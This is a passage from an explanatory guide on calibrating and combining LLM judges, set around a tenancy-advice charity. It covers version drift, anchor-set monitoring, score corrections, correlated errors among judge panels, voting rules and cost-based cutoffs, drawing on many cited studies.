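| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

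All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would think its students' writing had become much worse. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchor essays removed that false decline on average and left an error of no more than 13 points in 95% of trials.

Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while agreement with people stayed the same. This prediction was wrong for four of the five pairs, at least when agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is sensitive to a constant shift in scores. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from .36 to .25, while the correlation rose from .51 to .53.

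*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how a change in judge version affects decisions made with a fixed cutoff. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each scored 220 machine-learning research proposals, and proposals scoring 6 or more were accepted. The two versions disagreed on 32.7% of the decisions. Some of that disagreement was probably random variation between runs, but GPT-5.5 was also clearly harsher. Converting GPT-5.4's scores to GPT-5.5's scale, with a correction fitted on 48 anchor proposals, cut the disagreement to 19.1%.

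The versions disagreed on only 12.5% of the anchors, which understated the problem. Half of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed proposals, so fewer may have been close to the cutoff. The charity's anchors should include plenty of borderline replies.

A new version of a judge model can change the spread of scores even when the average barely moves. The newer of two Gemma models scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, so its average stayed about the same. This may well have been an improvement, because its scores tracked human reviewers better than those of the other five open-weight judges in the study. When Mistral Small was updated from 3.1 to 3.2, the newer version gave 93% of the proposals a single score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading the explanations might not have noticed.

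Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new version in this order:

1. If more than half of its scores are identical, or it barely separates clean proposals from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If its ranking differs from the old version's by more than either version's ranking differs between runs, rescore the outputs or keep the old judge.
3. If only the overall level has moved and more than 10% of decisions have changed, fit a new correction.

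They chose these limits after seeing much of their data, but the rules then gave sensible diagnoses for two more pairs of models.

A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and successive MiniMax releases. Only two showed a statistically clear improvement in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models.

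### Monitoring a judge with an anchor set

If the charity's average score drops one week, either the replies have become worse or the judge has become harsher. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to tell which happened. The program regularly has the judge score an item from an anchor set. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge.

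Sunkavalli tested a small version of this monitor. Both versions of a model score the same 20 essays, and a paired *t*-test checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The monitor had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes, with false alarms in 4 to 6% of tests. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions required about 100 essays.

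The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest shift the charity wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the approximate number is:

*m* = 8 × (*SD* / shift)²

*SD* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores for the same reply. If each score has repeat noise of 1 point and the versions differ in no other way, *SD* is about 1.4. The charity would then need about 16 anchors to detect a shift of one point and 64 to detect half a point. Averaging four runs per anchor would reduce the 64 to 16, but the reduction would be smaller if the versions also react differently to particular replies.

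This comparison needs no human scores, but the charity should save the old version's scores before any update, because the old model may become unavailable, as one did during Sunkavalli's study. The charity should also compare weak and strong anchors separately, or it could miss a change like Gemma's, where the two groups' shifts nearly cancelled out.

### Offsets and straight-line corrections

A correction maps the judge's scores onto the human scale using anchors that have both kinds of score. The simplest is the mean offset that Sunkavalli used:

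corrected score = *x* − (*J* − *H*)

Here *x* is the judge's score, and *J* and *H* are the judge's and the humans' average scores on the anchors. Estimating an offset takes few anchors because it is only one number. Across the 12 judges, 10 anchors reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167, and 100 anchors reduced it to 160. An offset fails when the judge scores weak outputs too high and strong ones too low, as in the compressed essay sets.

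Linear equating also matches the spread of the scores:

corrected score = *H* + (*S*ₕ / *S*ⱼ) × (*x* − *J*)

*S*ₕ and *S*ⱼ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores. Linear regression uses a similar formula but multiplies the slope by the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is designed to predict each output's human score, so it pulls noisy scores towards the average.

The difference matters at a cutoff. With the charity's unbiased judge, which has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, the three corrections give these results:

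| Correction | Original score that becomes 8 | Published | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | 8.0 | 144 | 30% | 66% |
| Linear equating | 8.6 | 67 | 43% | 43% |
| Linear regression | 9.5 | 17 | 63% | 16% |

With linear equating, the charity publishes exactly as many replies as meet the bar, but more than half of those it publishes fall below it. With regression, it publishes only replies whose expected quality is at least 8, but leaves out most of the replies that meet the bar. All three corrections keep the replies in the same order, so choosing between them only changes the cutoff. If the charity wants the cutoff to correspond to a certain chance that a reply is acceptable, it has to estimate that chance separately.

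Straight-line corrections can be badly wrong when the anchors cover too little of the scale. The older Gemma model gave Zhang and Yang's anchors scores only between 6 and 8. A line fitted to 24 of these anchors had a slope of 2.5, which would turn an old score of 6 into 3.3. On other proposals, the line made the average gap between the two versions much larger than it was without correction.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, points out that a slope near zero is also a warning. The judge's scores then barely predict the human ones, so the correction gives every output roughly the average score. The charity would need to change the prompt or the judge.

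A straight line also can't fit a curved relationship, however many anchors it has. Morandi compared a straight line with a small neural network, using a simulated judge and GPT-4's scores in place of human scores. Their average errors were about the same with 100 anchors. With 1,500, the line's error was 0.359 points on a five-point scale and the network's was 0.320.

For most pipelines, 50 to 100 anchors seem a reasonable start. Morandi estimates that a straight-line correction stops improving after about 30 to 50 anchors, while *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling with fewer than about 40 did not reliably help. These figures apply only if the anchors resemble the outputs the judge will score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that the relation between score and quality can differ between systems. If the charity changes the model that writes its replies, it needs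 some new human scores to check that the old correction still works.

### Quantile matching and isotonic regression

Quantile matching replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. If 90% of the judge's anchor scores are 8 or lower, and 90% of the human scores are 7 or lower, an 8 becomes a 7. As a formula:

corrected score = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ⱼ(*x*))

*F*ⱼ(*x*) is the share of the judge's anchor scores at or below *x*, and *F*ₕ⁻¹ gives the human score at the same percentile. This mapping fits curves and uneven compression that a straight line cannot fit.

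Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, make the best case for this method. They compared 17 corrections using four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five datasets with human scores from 1 to 5. They fitted each correction on part of the data and tested it on another 30%. These are the median results, with the uncorrected figures worked back from the improvements they report:

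| Correction | Average error | Distance between score distributions | Exact matches with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

The distance in the third column measures how far the scores would have to move for the two distributions to match. Quantile matching is clearly best on that measure, but the methods are close on the other two. The median rank correlation with people's scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Subasic and colleagues did not test pass/fail decisions, so the charity can't assume that quantile matching would also make the fewest mistakes at its cutoff.

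For corrections fitted in one go, using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the average error by only 4.3%. The dataset mattered more than the number of labels. On BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric, no method reached the target error that most methods reached on other datasets. The charity may therefore need separate corrections for deposits and evictions if its judge treats them differently.

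Sunkavalli got a worse result from quantile matching. With 100 anchors, its typical error was 178 points, compared with 160 for a simple offset. One likely reason is that ENEM totals can take 26 values, leaving about four anchors per value, whereas a five-point scale has only four boundaries to estimate. Sunkavalli's measure also squares the errors, which favours methods that pull scores towards the average.

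Quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which output, so, as Morandi notes, it can match the overall distribution while getting individual items wrong. Even a judge that scored at random would have a perfect-looking histogram after correction. The charity should also check the correlation between judge and human scores, which does reveal this fault.

The formula can also go wrong when many replies share a score. In the earlier histogram, 610 of the charity's 1,000 replies scored 7, and 83% scored 7 or lower. Suppose the advisers gave 69% of the replies a 7 or lower and 93% an 8 or lower. The 83% position falls among the advisers' 8s, so the formula turns every 7 into an 8, and the charity publishes 780 replies instead of 170. Using the middle of the range that the 7s occupy, about 53%, would keep them as 7s.

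Isotonic regression does use the pairing of judge and human scores. It finds the corrected scores that best fit the human scores while never giving a higher judge score a lower corrected score. Suppose replies that the judge scored 7 have an average human score of 7.1, and those it scored 8 average only 6.9. Because these averages are in the wrong order, the method gives both groups a corrected score of about 7.0. That may reflect the anchors accurately, but it removes the distinction between 7 and 8 that the charity wanted to use as its cutoff.

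Like linear regression, isotonic regression narrows the range of scores, which is probably why it slightly worsened the match between distributions in the table. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct three harsh medical judges against 300 expert-panel scores of model diagnoses. The correction removed the average difference between the judges and the panel, but it also narrowed the range of scores by raising them toward the scale's maximum of 5.

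*Causal Judge Evaluation* explains that the corrected score stays constant above the highest anchor score. If the highest anchor score is 9, an output scored 10 gets the same corrected score as one scored 9. If that corrected score is 7.8, no output can pass a cutoff of 8.

Sometimes it is best not to correct the scores. Zhang and Yang tried five corrections, using 40 anchors to convert scores between the two Gemma versions, and all five increased the error. The average error was 1.01 points without correction, 1.20 with an offset or a straight line, and 1.37 with isotonic regression. The charity should leave some human-scored replies out when fitting a correction, then check that the correction improves decisions on those replies.

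### Modelling severity directly

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute treat severity as one term in a statistical model of the scores. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a formula close to the item response one given earlier. Each output has a position φ on a hidden scale, and cutpoints divide this scale into the visible scores:

*P*(score ≤ *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c*ⱼ − φ)))

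The cutpoint *c*ⱼ separates a score of *j* from the next one up. A harsh judge lowers φ by a fixed amount, but the effect on visible scores depends on the reply's starting position. Suppose a judge is 1 unit harsher than the advisers on the hidden scale. A reply with a 50% chance of scoring 8 or more with the advisers has a 27% chance with the judge, while a reply with a 95% chance drops to 87%. Severity therefore matters most for replies near the cutoff, and the model never predicts scores beyond the ends of the scale.

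The model can include other terms, such as the length of a reply or whether the judge and the writer belong to the same model family. It can also show how much disagreement comes from differences in severity. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between people and judges was below zero. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average tendency from the model and recalculated alpha, it rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from severity. All their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can do but are not evidence of how real judges behave. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* gives a shorter account of the method and links to free software for fitting the models.

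The basic version gives people and judges the same cutpoints, so it can't represent a judge that rarely uses the ends of the scale. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, give people and judges separate cutpoints and work from the judge's score probabilities. They fitted the model on 20 to 320 human labels for six judges. Its predictions of human ratings were more accurate on average than the judges' raw probabilities, and better calibrated.

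They also found that all six judges scored longer responses lower than people did, although the usual complaint is that judges favour length. A charity that subtracted points for length because other judges favour it could move its own judge's scores further from people's. Maia Polo and colleagues caution that the estimates can mislead if the model leaves out something that affects the scores.

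## Averaging runs and combining judges

The charity could score each reply several times, by running one judge repeatedly or by using several judges. It would then have to combine those scores into one decision. Extra scores help only if their errors differ, because combining them cannot remove an error they all share.

### How correlated errors limit averaging

Suppose the charity averages *k* scores for each reply. Each score has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the summed errors is made up of *k* variances of σ² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives the error variance of the average:

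σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/*k*. If they are identical, *r* is 1 and the average is no better than one score.

The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would have the same error variance when averaged. Setting σ²/*n* equal to the expression above gives:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation *r* of 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so even a hundred judges would count as fewer than two.

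In the running example, the replies have an average quality of 6.5, the bar and cutoff are both 8, and a single score has an error of 1 point. Averaging changes the results like this:

| Scores averaged | Error of the average | Published | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 144 | 30% | 66% |
| Four, independent errors | 0.50 | 90 | 56% | 75% |
| Four, *r* = 0.5 | 0.79 | 120 | 38% | 69% |
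| Nine, *r* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 115 | 41% | 70% |
| Unlimited, *r* = 0.5 | 0.71 | 110 | 43% | 70% |

The formula also covers repeated runs of one judge, where *r* is the share of the judge's error variance that stays the same from run to run. With the earlier mix of stable errors (0.6) and repeat noise (0.8), *r* is 0.36. Four runs count as 1.9 independent ones and raise precision to 42%, and no number of runs would raise it above 49%.

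Severity doesn't affect *r*, and averaging doesn't remove it. If one judge scores 1 point too high and another 0.5 points too high, their average is 0.75 points too high.

To measure *r*, the charity needs an anchor set, on which it subtracts the human score from each judge's score and correlates the differences. Correlating the raw scores would not work, because two accurate judges' scores rise and fall together with the quality of the replies. Each human score should be an average of several advisers' ratings, since a single adviser's mistake would shift every judge's difference in the same direction and make *r* look too high.

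### How often judges share errors

Repeated runs of the same judge can add almost no information. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge several times on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. The MiniMax models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes.

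Combining judge models from different companies helps less than the number of judges suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 judges with uncorrelated errors.

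The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently at the same individual rates, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. On the three other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The charity would need human labels to know which judge was best.

Judge pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 average for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the average correlation and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

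Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs on which the judges disagreed.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. The study covers classification and pairwise preferences, so correlations for scores from 1 to 10 could differ. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 labelled items, which gives the charity an idea of how many it would need for its own estimates.

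*SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels online shopping data, combined 21 judge configurations that counted as only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family was worth more than adding another prompt. Whether a panel beats its best judge probably depends on both the error correlation *r* and how far that judge is ahead of the others.

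Judges sometimes share few of their errors. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined verdicts that four safety judges reversed on clear cases. For every pair of judges, fewer than 20% of the cases reversed by either judge were reversed by both. A majority vote can reduce errors like these, especially when they are uncommon. If three judges each independently reverse 30% of their verdicts, their majority reverses 22%, but if each reverses 10%, the majority reverses 3%.

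Varying the prompt as well as the model may also help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels scoring sentiment and toxicity had less bias when their members differed in both model and other settings than when they differed only in model.

Scale, a company that sells AI data and evaluation services, says its results for the same test changed by as much as 10 to 15% from one day to the next. Using three judges with slightly reworded prompts cut the variance by at least half. Three independent judges would have cut statistical variance by two thirds, so if that is what Scale means by variance, a cut of half implies a correlation of 0.25 between the judges. The company gives few details of the test.

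### Mean, median, majority or unanimity

Suppose the charity uses three equally good judges with an error correlation of 0.5. These are the results for the same 1,000 replies, of which 67 meet the bar:

| Rule for publishing | False accepts | False rejects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores 8 or more | 100 | 23 | 30% | 66% |
| The mean is 8 or more | 77 | 21 | 37% | 68% |
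| Most judges score 8 or more | 81 | 22 | 36% | 68% |
| All three score 8 or more | 29 | 38 | 50% | 43% |
| At least one scores 8 or more | 192 | 9 | 23% | 86% |

With an odd number of judges, the median gives the same decisions as a majority vote, because the middle score reaches the cutoff of 8 exactly when most scores do.

The mean does slightly better here because it uses the distance of each score from the cutoff. Suppose three judges give a reply 8, 8 and 3, and the 3 comes from the only judge that noticed a wrong deadline. The mean is 6.3, so the reply fails, though it would pass a majority vote. If the 3 were instead a parsing error, the majority vote would be right. The median is therefore safer when occasional scores are nonsense, and the mean is better when extreme scores are usually justified.

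Requiring unanimity removes most of the false accepts, but mainly because it is stricter. If the charity kept the mean and raised its cutoff to about 8.5, it would publish as many replies as it does under unanimity, with a precision of 52%. Using the mean also lets the charity choose how strict to be, whereas under unanimity every added judge makes the rule stricter.

Averaging can change the effect of a cutoff even if the number stays the same. When scores are rounded to whole numbers, a cutoff of 8 works like 7.5 for a single score, but scores of 8, 8, 8 and 7 average 7.75 and fail. Partly for this reason, a charity that moves from one run to four will publish fewer replies, and it should set the cutoff again.

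Differences in judges' severity also affect the combined result. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which takes the majority verdict of three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the assertions it checked, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%. A unanimous rule could have passed no more than 41.7%, so the strictest judge would have had the most influence. With a majority, no judge can pass or fail an assertion alone. The charity can reduce the problem further by correcting for each judge's severity before combining the scores.

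A majority vote does little to correct leniency that most judges share. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used 14 models to check feedback that language models had written on 366 incorrect student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught only 19.2%.

The researchers then tried a minority veto, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. About 92.5% of the feedback was already valid, so the veto would raise precision only to about 94.5%. Jain and colleagues used human labels to choose the threshold of four, and the best threshold could be different for another set of judges.

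They also found that missing votes can distort a majority rule. The judges returned no usable label 9.7% of the time. When the researchers used the majority vote to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. Recovering most of the missing labels reduced it to 4.8. The veto was much less affected because it counted only votes against. The charity's program should request a missing score again rather than silently treat it as a pass or a fail.

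Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested every panel of one to six models on 492 database queries, with a panel accepting a query only if all its members did. They checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten test databases. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three accepted less than about 60% of the incorrect queries and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones.

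The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. CodeGemma wrote correct queries for almost every prompt, yet it was the weakest single judge. A model that writes good tenancy advice for the charity may therefore not be able to recognize it.

Judges can also debate before giving a verdict. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3 4B with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy rose by 24 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict, reaching 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own. The program also replaced unreadable responses with default or earlier verdicts without recording them, so debate may not have caused the whole increase.

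### How many votes are enough

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates how many pairwise votes it takes to match the majority verdict of 50 runs. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time. Three votes were enough for about 90%, and 11 were enough for 95%. On the 15 questions where the judges' verdicts varied most, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The 50-run majority shows only which answer the judge usually picks, which may be the wrong one.

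At a fixed cutoff, the number of votes needed depends on how often a reply passes on a single run. The charity's repairs reply passed 70% of the time. A majority of three independent runs would publish it 78% of the time, and a majority of 11 would publish it 92% of the time. If a reply passes 55% of the time, a majority of 11 would publish it only 63% of the time. The deposits reply passed on all ten runs, so it doesn't need extra votes. A program can save calls by stopping as soon as the remaining votes can't change the result, which may happen after six votes out of 11.

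The best evidence on cost comes from Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four responses, one of them marked as correct. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10, and its choice counted as right only if the correct response alone had the highest average. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

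| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| One run with a specific criterion | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| Eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| Eight runs with a specific criterion | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| Eight runs with a scored example | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| Eight runs with every technique | 82.6% | 6.8× |

Lail and Markham wrote the criterion, a single sentence for each type of question, before collecting any data. For maths, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate answer. Together, the criterion and eight runs raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points.

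The other techniques beat a single run but did not reliably improve this combination. Including a scored example improved a single run by 1 to 2 points, but the benefit disappeared with eight runs. Escalating uncertain cases to a stronger model was also worse value than running a smaller model eight times.

The highest accuracy, 85.8%, came from eight runs of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with a criterion, at only 1.3 times the cost of one GPT-5.4 run. Lail and Markham assume that the provider charges for the prompt only once when it returns several scores, so sending eight separate requests could cost much more. About 70% of the improvement came from the first three runs, so the charity could sensibly start with three.

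Much of the improvement may have come from breaking ties. GPT-5.4 had ties in 20.4% of cases with one run and 4.5% with eight, and every tie counted as a mistake. If every tie was between the correct response and one other, choosing at random would have given about 82% accuracy with one run and 84% with eight. The benefit beyond breaking ties could be larger than that difference, because some ties may have excluded the correct response.

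In Lail and Markham's study, averaging eight runs improved accuracy by 9.8 points at temperature 1 but by only 4.6 points at temperature 0, while single runs were about equally accurate at both. A charity that averages several runs should therefore probably keep the temperature above 0. The study tested only whether the judge could find the best of four responses, so the charity can't assume the same improvement with a fixed cutoff.

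### Learning how much to trust each judge

If the charity has human scores, it can give better judges more weight, though this can't supply information that none of the judges has. In Kohli's study, simple weighting by each judge's accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of its error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, let the weights change from one output to the next. Their method, Jury-on-Demand, has four steps:

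1. For each of ten judges, train a model to predict from features such as length, readability and topic whether the judge's score will be close to the human one.
2. Use these models to predict how reliable every judge will be on a new output.
3. Keep the most reliable judges, with the size of the jury chosen in advance on labelled data.
4. Average their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

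In one test, the judges rated how well answers were supported by retrieved documents. Jury-on-Demand had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.65 for fixed weights from a regression, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. Fixed weights, which are much simpler, therefore gave most of the improvement over the plain average. Jury-on-Demand carried over only partly to subject areas missing from its training data. These results are rank correlations, which don't show whether the weighted scores suit a particular cutoff.

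Weighting judges by how much they agree with each other can reward a bias they share. If every judge likes bullet points, for example, they will agree about replies with bullet points. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that in a simple model with one quality factor and one shared bias, no amount of scoring data is enough to tell the two apart.

Their solution is to change the suspected cause of the bias and leave the quality alone. The charity could take 32 replies, add bullet points without changing the advice, and have every judge score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores then comes from the formatting. VoirDire reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to such rewrites, then chooses the judges' weights, *w*, to maximize:

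Var(*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *Gw* + ρ|*w*|²)

Here *x* contains all the judges' adjusted scores for one reply, and *G* records how strongly those scores move, separately and together, when the formatting changes. The top line rewards weights that separate the replies, and the bottom line penalizes weights that make the combined score respond to the rewrites. The last term, with strength ρ, keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

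Shin and Sala tested the method with panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight models, and it did best on 11 of 12 datasets. The benefit varied widely. On Yelp reviews, the average error was 0.51, compared with 1.09 for a plain average of the judges. Accuracy on human preferences rose from 55.1% to 64.6% for Chatbot Arena, but only from 61.3% to 62.4% for MT-Bench.

The method depends on good rewrites. If adding bullet points makes a tenancy reply easier to follow, the judges are right to raise its score, and VoirDire would wrongly reduce that part of the score. A shared bias may also remain if no rewrite tests for it. The researchers used labelled data to choose the rewrites and settings, so the method still requires human scores. Even without the weighting, the charity can use the paired test to check, with little effort, whether all its judges share a preference.

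### A deployment at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, used repeated runs to reduce false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that look for problems such as unsafe advice, factual errors and excessive praise. Their flags go to human analysts and don't block anything from reaching teachers or students. Almost all the flags were false, so the analysts had little time for real problems.

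The team made three changes at once. Up to five runs of one judge had to fail a response before the evaluator flagged it. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator and rewrote many rubrics so that only clear and substantial problems would fail. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed problems among them rose from 24 to 43. This raised precision per flag from 0.6% to 49%.

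The panels probably account for only a small part of this improvement. When the team changed only the number of runs on three evaluators, going from one to three cut their flags by about 40% on average. If the same cut had applied to all 4,002 flags without losing any of the 24 real problems, precision would have risen only to 1%. Two of those three evaluators later went back to a single run. Five of the 21 evaluators use one run, including the readability evaluator, whose flag rate still fell from 11.28% to zero. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from their records that the rubric changes were the main cause.

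The remaining flags show that agreement between runs is weak evidence. The completeness evaluator required five failing runs to raise a flag, and all 20 of its flags were false. Two evaluators that used a single run, for malformed and cut-off responses, found 30 of the 43 confirmed problems.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The team used the same 2,482 cases to choose its settings and measure the results, so the figures may be too favourable. It checked the original flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Nobody labelled the cases that the evaluators didn't flag, so the number of missed problems is unknown.

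To check that the evaluators still caught severe failures, the team created 570 synthetic examples and removed any that were borderline. The new evaluators caught all of them. But some evaluators had very few examples, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The test also provides little evidence about moderate or ambiguous failures, which are most likely to pass on at least one of five runs.

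The charity should not copy this rule to decide what to publish. The rule leaves a response unflagged if any run passes it, so the charity would publish a reply whenever at least one score reached the cutoff. That had the most false accepts in the earlier comparison. The rule suits MagicSchool because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and other safeguards operate separately, but nobody reads the charity's replies before tenants do.

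## Setting the cutoff for each task

However the charity combines its scores, it still has to decide what number a reply must reach. Setting the cutoff equal to the quality bar worked badly in the earlier calculation, where both were 8 and only 30% of the published replies were good enough. With some human labels, the charity can choose a better number:

1. Collect outputs from one task, and score them with the judge exactly as it will run in production.
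2. Draw a sample that includes many outputs with scores near the likely cutoff.
3. Ask people to label each one acceptable or not, without showing them its score.
4. Estimate the chance that an output is acceptable at each score.
5. Decide how much each kind of mistake costs, and choose the cutoff from those costs.
6. Freeze the cutoff and test it on new labels.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

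Suppose a reply has a probability *p* of being acceptable. A false accept costs *A*, a false reject costs *B*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Publishing the reply has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and discarding it has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. Publishing is cheaper when:

(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *B*

Adding *p* × *A* to both sides and dividing by *A* + *B* gives the rule:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

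The cutoff depends only on how bad a false accept is relative to a false reject. If they are equally bad, the charity should publish replies that are more likely than not to be acceptable. If a false accept is three times as bad, a reply needs at least a 75% chance of being acceptable.

The next table applies this to the batch with an average quality of 6.5, where 67 of 1,000 replies meet the bar and the judge's error is 1 point. As before, the figures don't account for rounding or the ends of the scale.

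| Cutoff | Chance that a reply with exactly this score is acceptable | Published | False accepts | False rejects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 144 | 100 | 23 | 30% | 66% |
| 8.5 | 24% | 79 | 47 | 35 | 40% | 47% |
| 9 | 36% | 39 | 19 | 47 | 51% | 30% |
| 9.5 | 50% | 17 | 6 | 56 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 64% | 7 | 2 | 62 | 74% | 7% |

Raising the cutoff from 8 to 9 increases precision from about 30% to 51% and cuts recall from 66% to 30%. If publishing a bad output and rejecting a good one count as equally serious mistakes, the best cutoff is 9.5, which produces 62 mistakes. Publishing nothing produces 67, so on this batch the judge is hardly worth running as the only check.

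A cutoff of 8 is right only if discarding a good reply is about six times as bad as publishing a bad one. A charity that gives legal advice probably has the opposite priority. If it considers publishing a bad reply three times as bad as discarding a good one, no score is high enough, because even a reply that scores 10 has only a 64% chance of being acceptable.

The rule uses the chance that an output scoring right at the cutoff meets the bar, which is lower than the precision of all outputs above the cutoff. A charity that instead asked for a precision of 50% would choose a cutoff of about 9 and publish replies scoring between 9 and 9.5, most of which are below the bar.

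Some false accepts are also worse than others, since a reply of quality 7.9 may have an awkward sentence while one of quality 5 may give the wrong deadline. If false accepts and false rejects get worse at the same rate as quality moves away from the bar, the charity should publish a reply when its expected quality is at least 8. As calculated earlier, that requires a judge score of at least 9.5.

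### Choosing which replies to label

In a random sample of 150 replies, only about six would score 9 or more. The charity would learn a lot about replies it was going to discard anyway and very little about the ones it might publish. It could instead choose the number of labels separately for each band of scores:

| Score | Replies | Labelled | Labelled acceptable | Replies that each label represents | Estimated acceptable replies |
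|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | 638 | 20 | 0 | 31.9 | 0 |
| 7 to 8 | 217 | 40 | 3 | 5.4 | 16 |
| 8 to 9 | 106 | 60 | 14 | 1.8 | 25 |
| 9 or more | 39 | 39 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The charity has to weight each label by the number of replies it represents. Without the weights, the estimated recall at a cutoff of 9 would be 54% (20 out of 37) instead of 33% (20 out of 61).

Recall is still uncertain because so few labels come from the low scores. None of the 20 labelled replies in the lowest band was acceptable, but the true share there could still be as high as 14%. That would mean 89 acceptable replies in the band and a recall of 13%. Precision is easier to estimate because it depends only on the replies that pass.

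Wang and colleagues sampled in this way in their study of Meta's Threads feed. The judge had labelled 48,876 records: 2,212 irrelevant, 14,138 partly relevant and 32,526 relevant. They drew 90 irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant records, taking the most from the borderline category. Three raters judged each record and agreed unanimously on only 118 of the 300. A further rater settled most of the rest. The charity's advisers are likely to disagree too, so more than one of them should judge each borderline reply.

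To get the chance at each score, the charity can fit a logistic curve to the labels:

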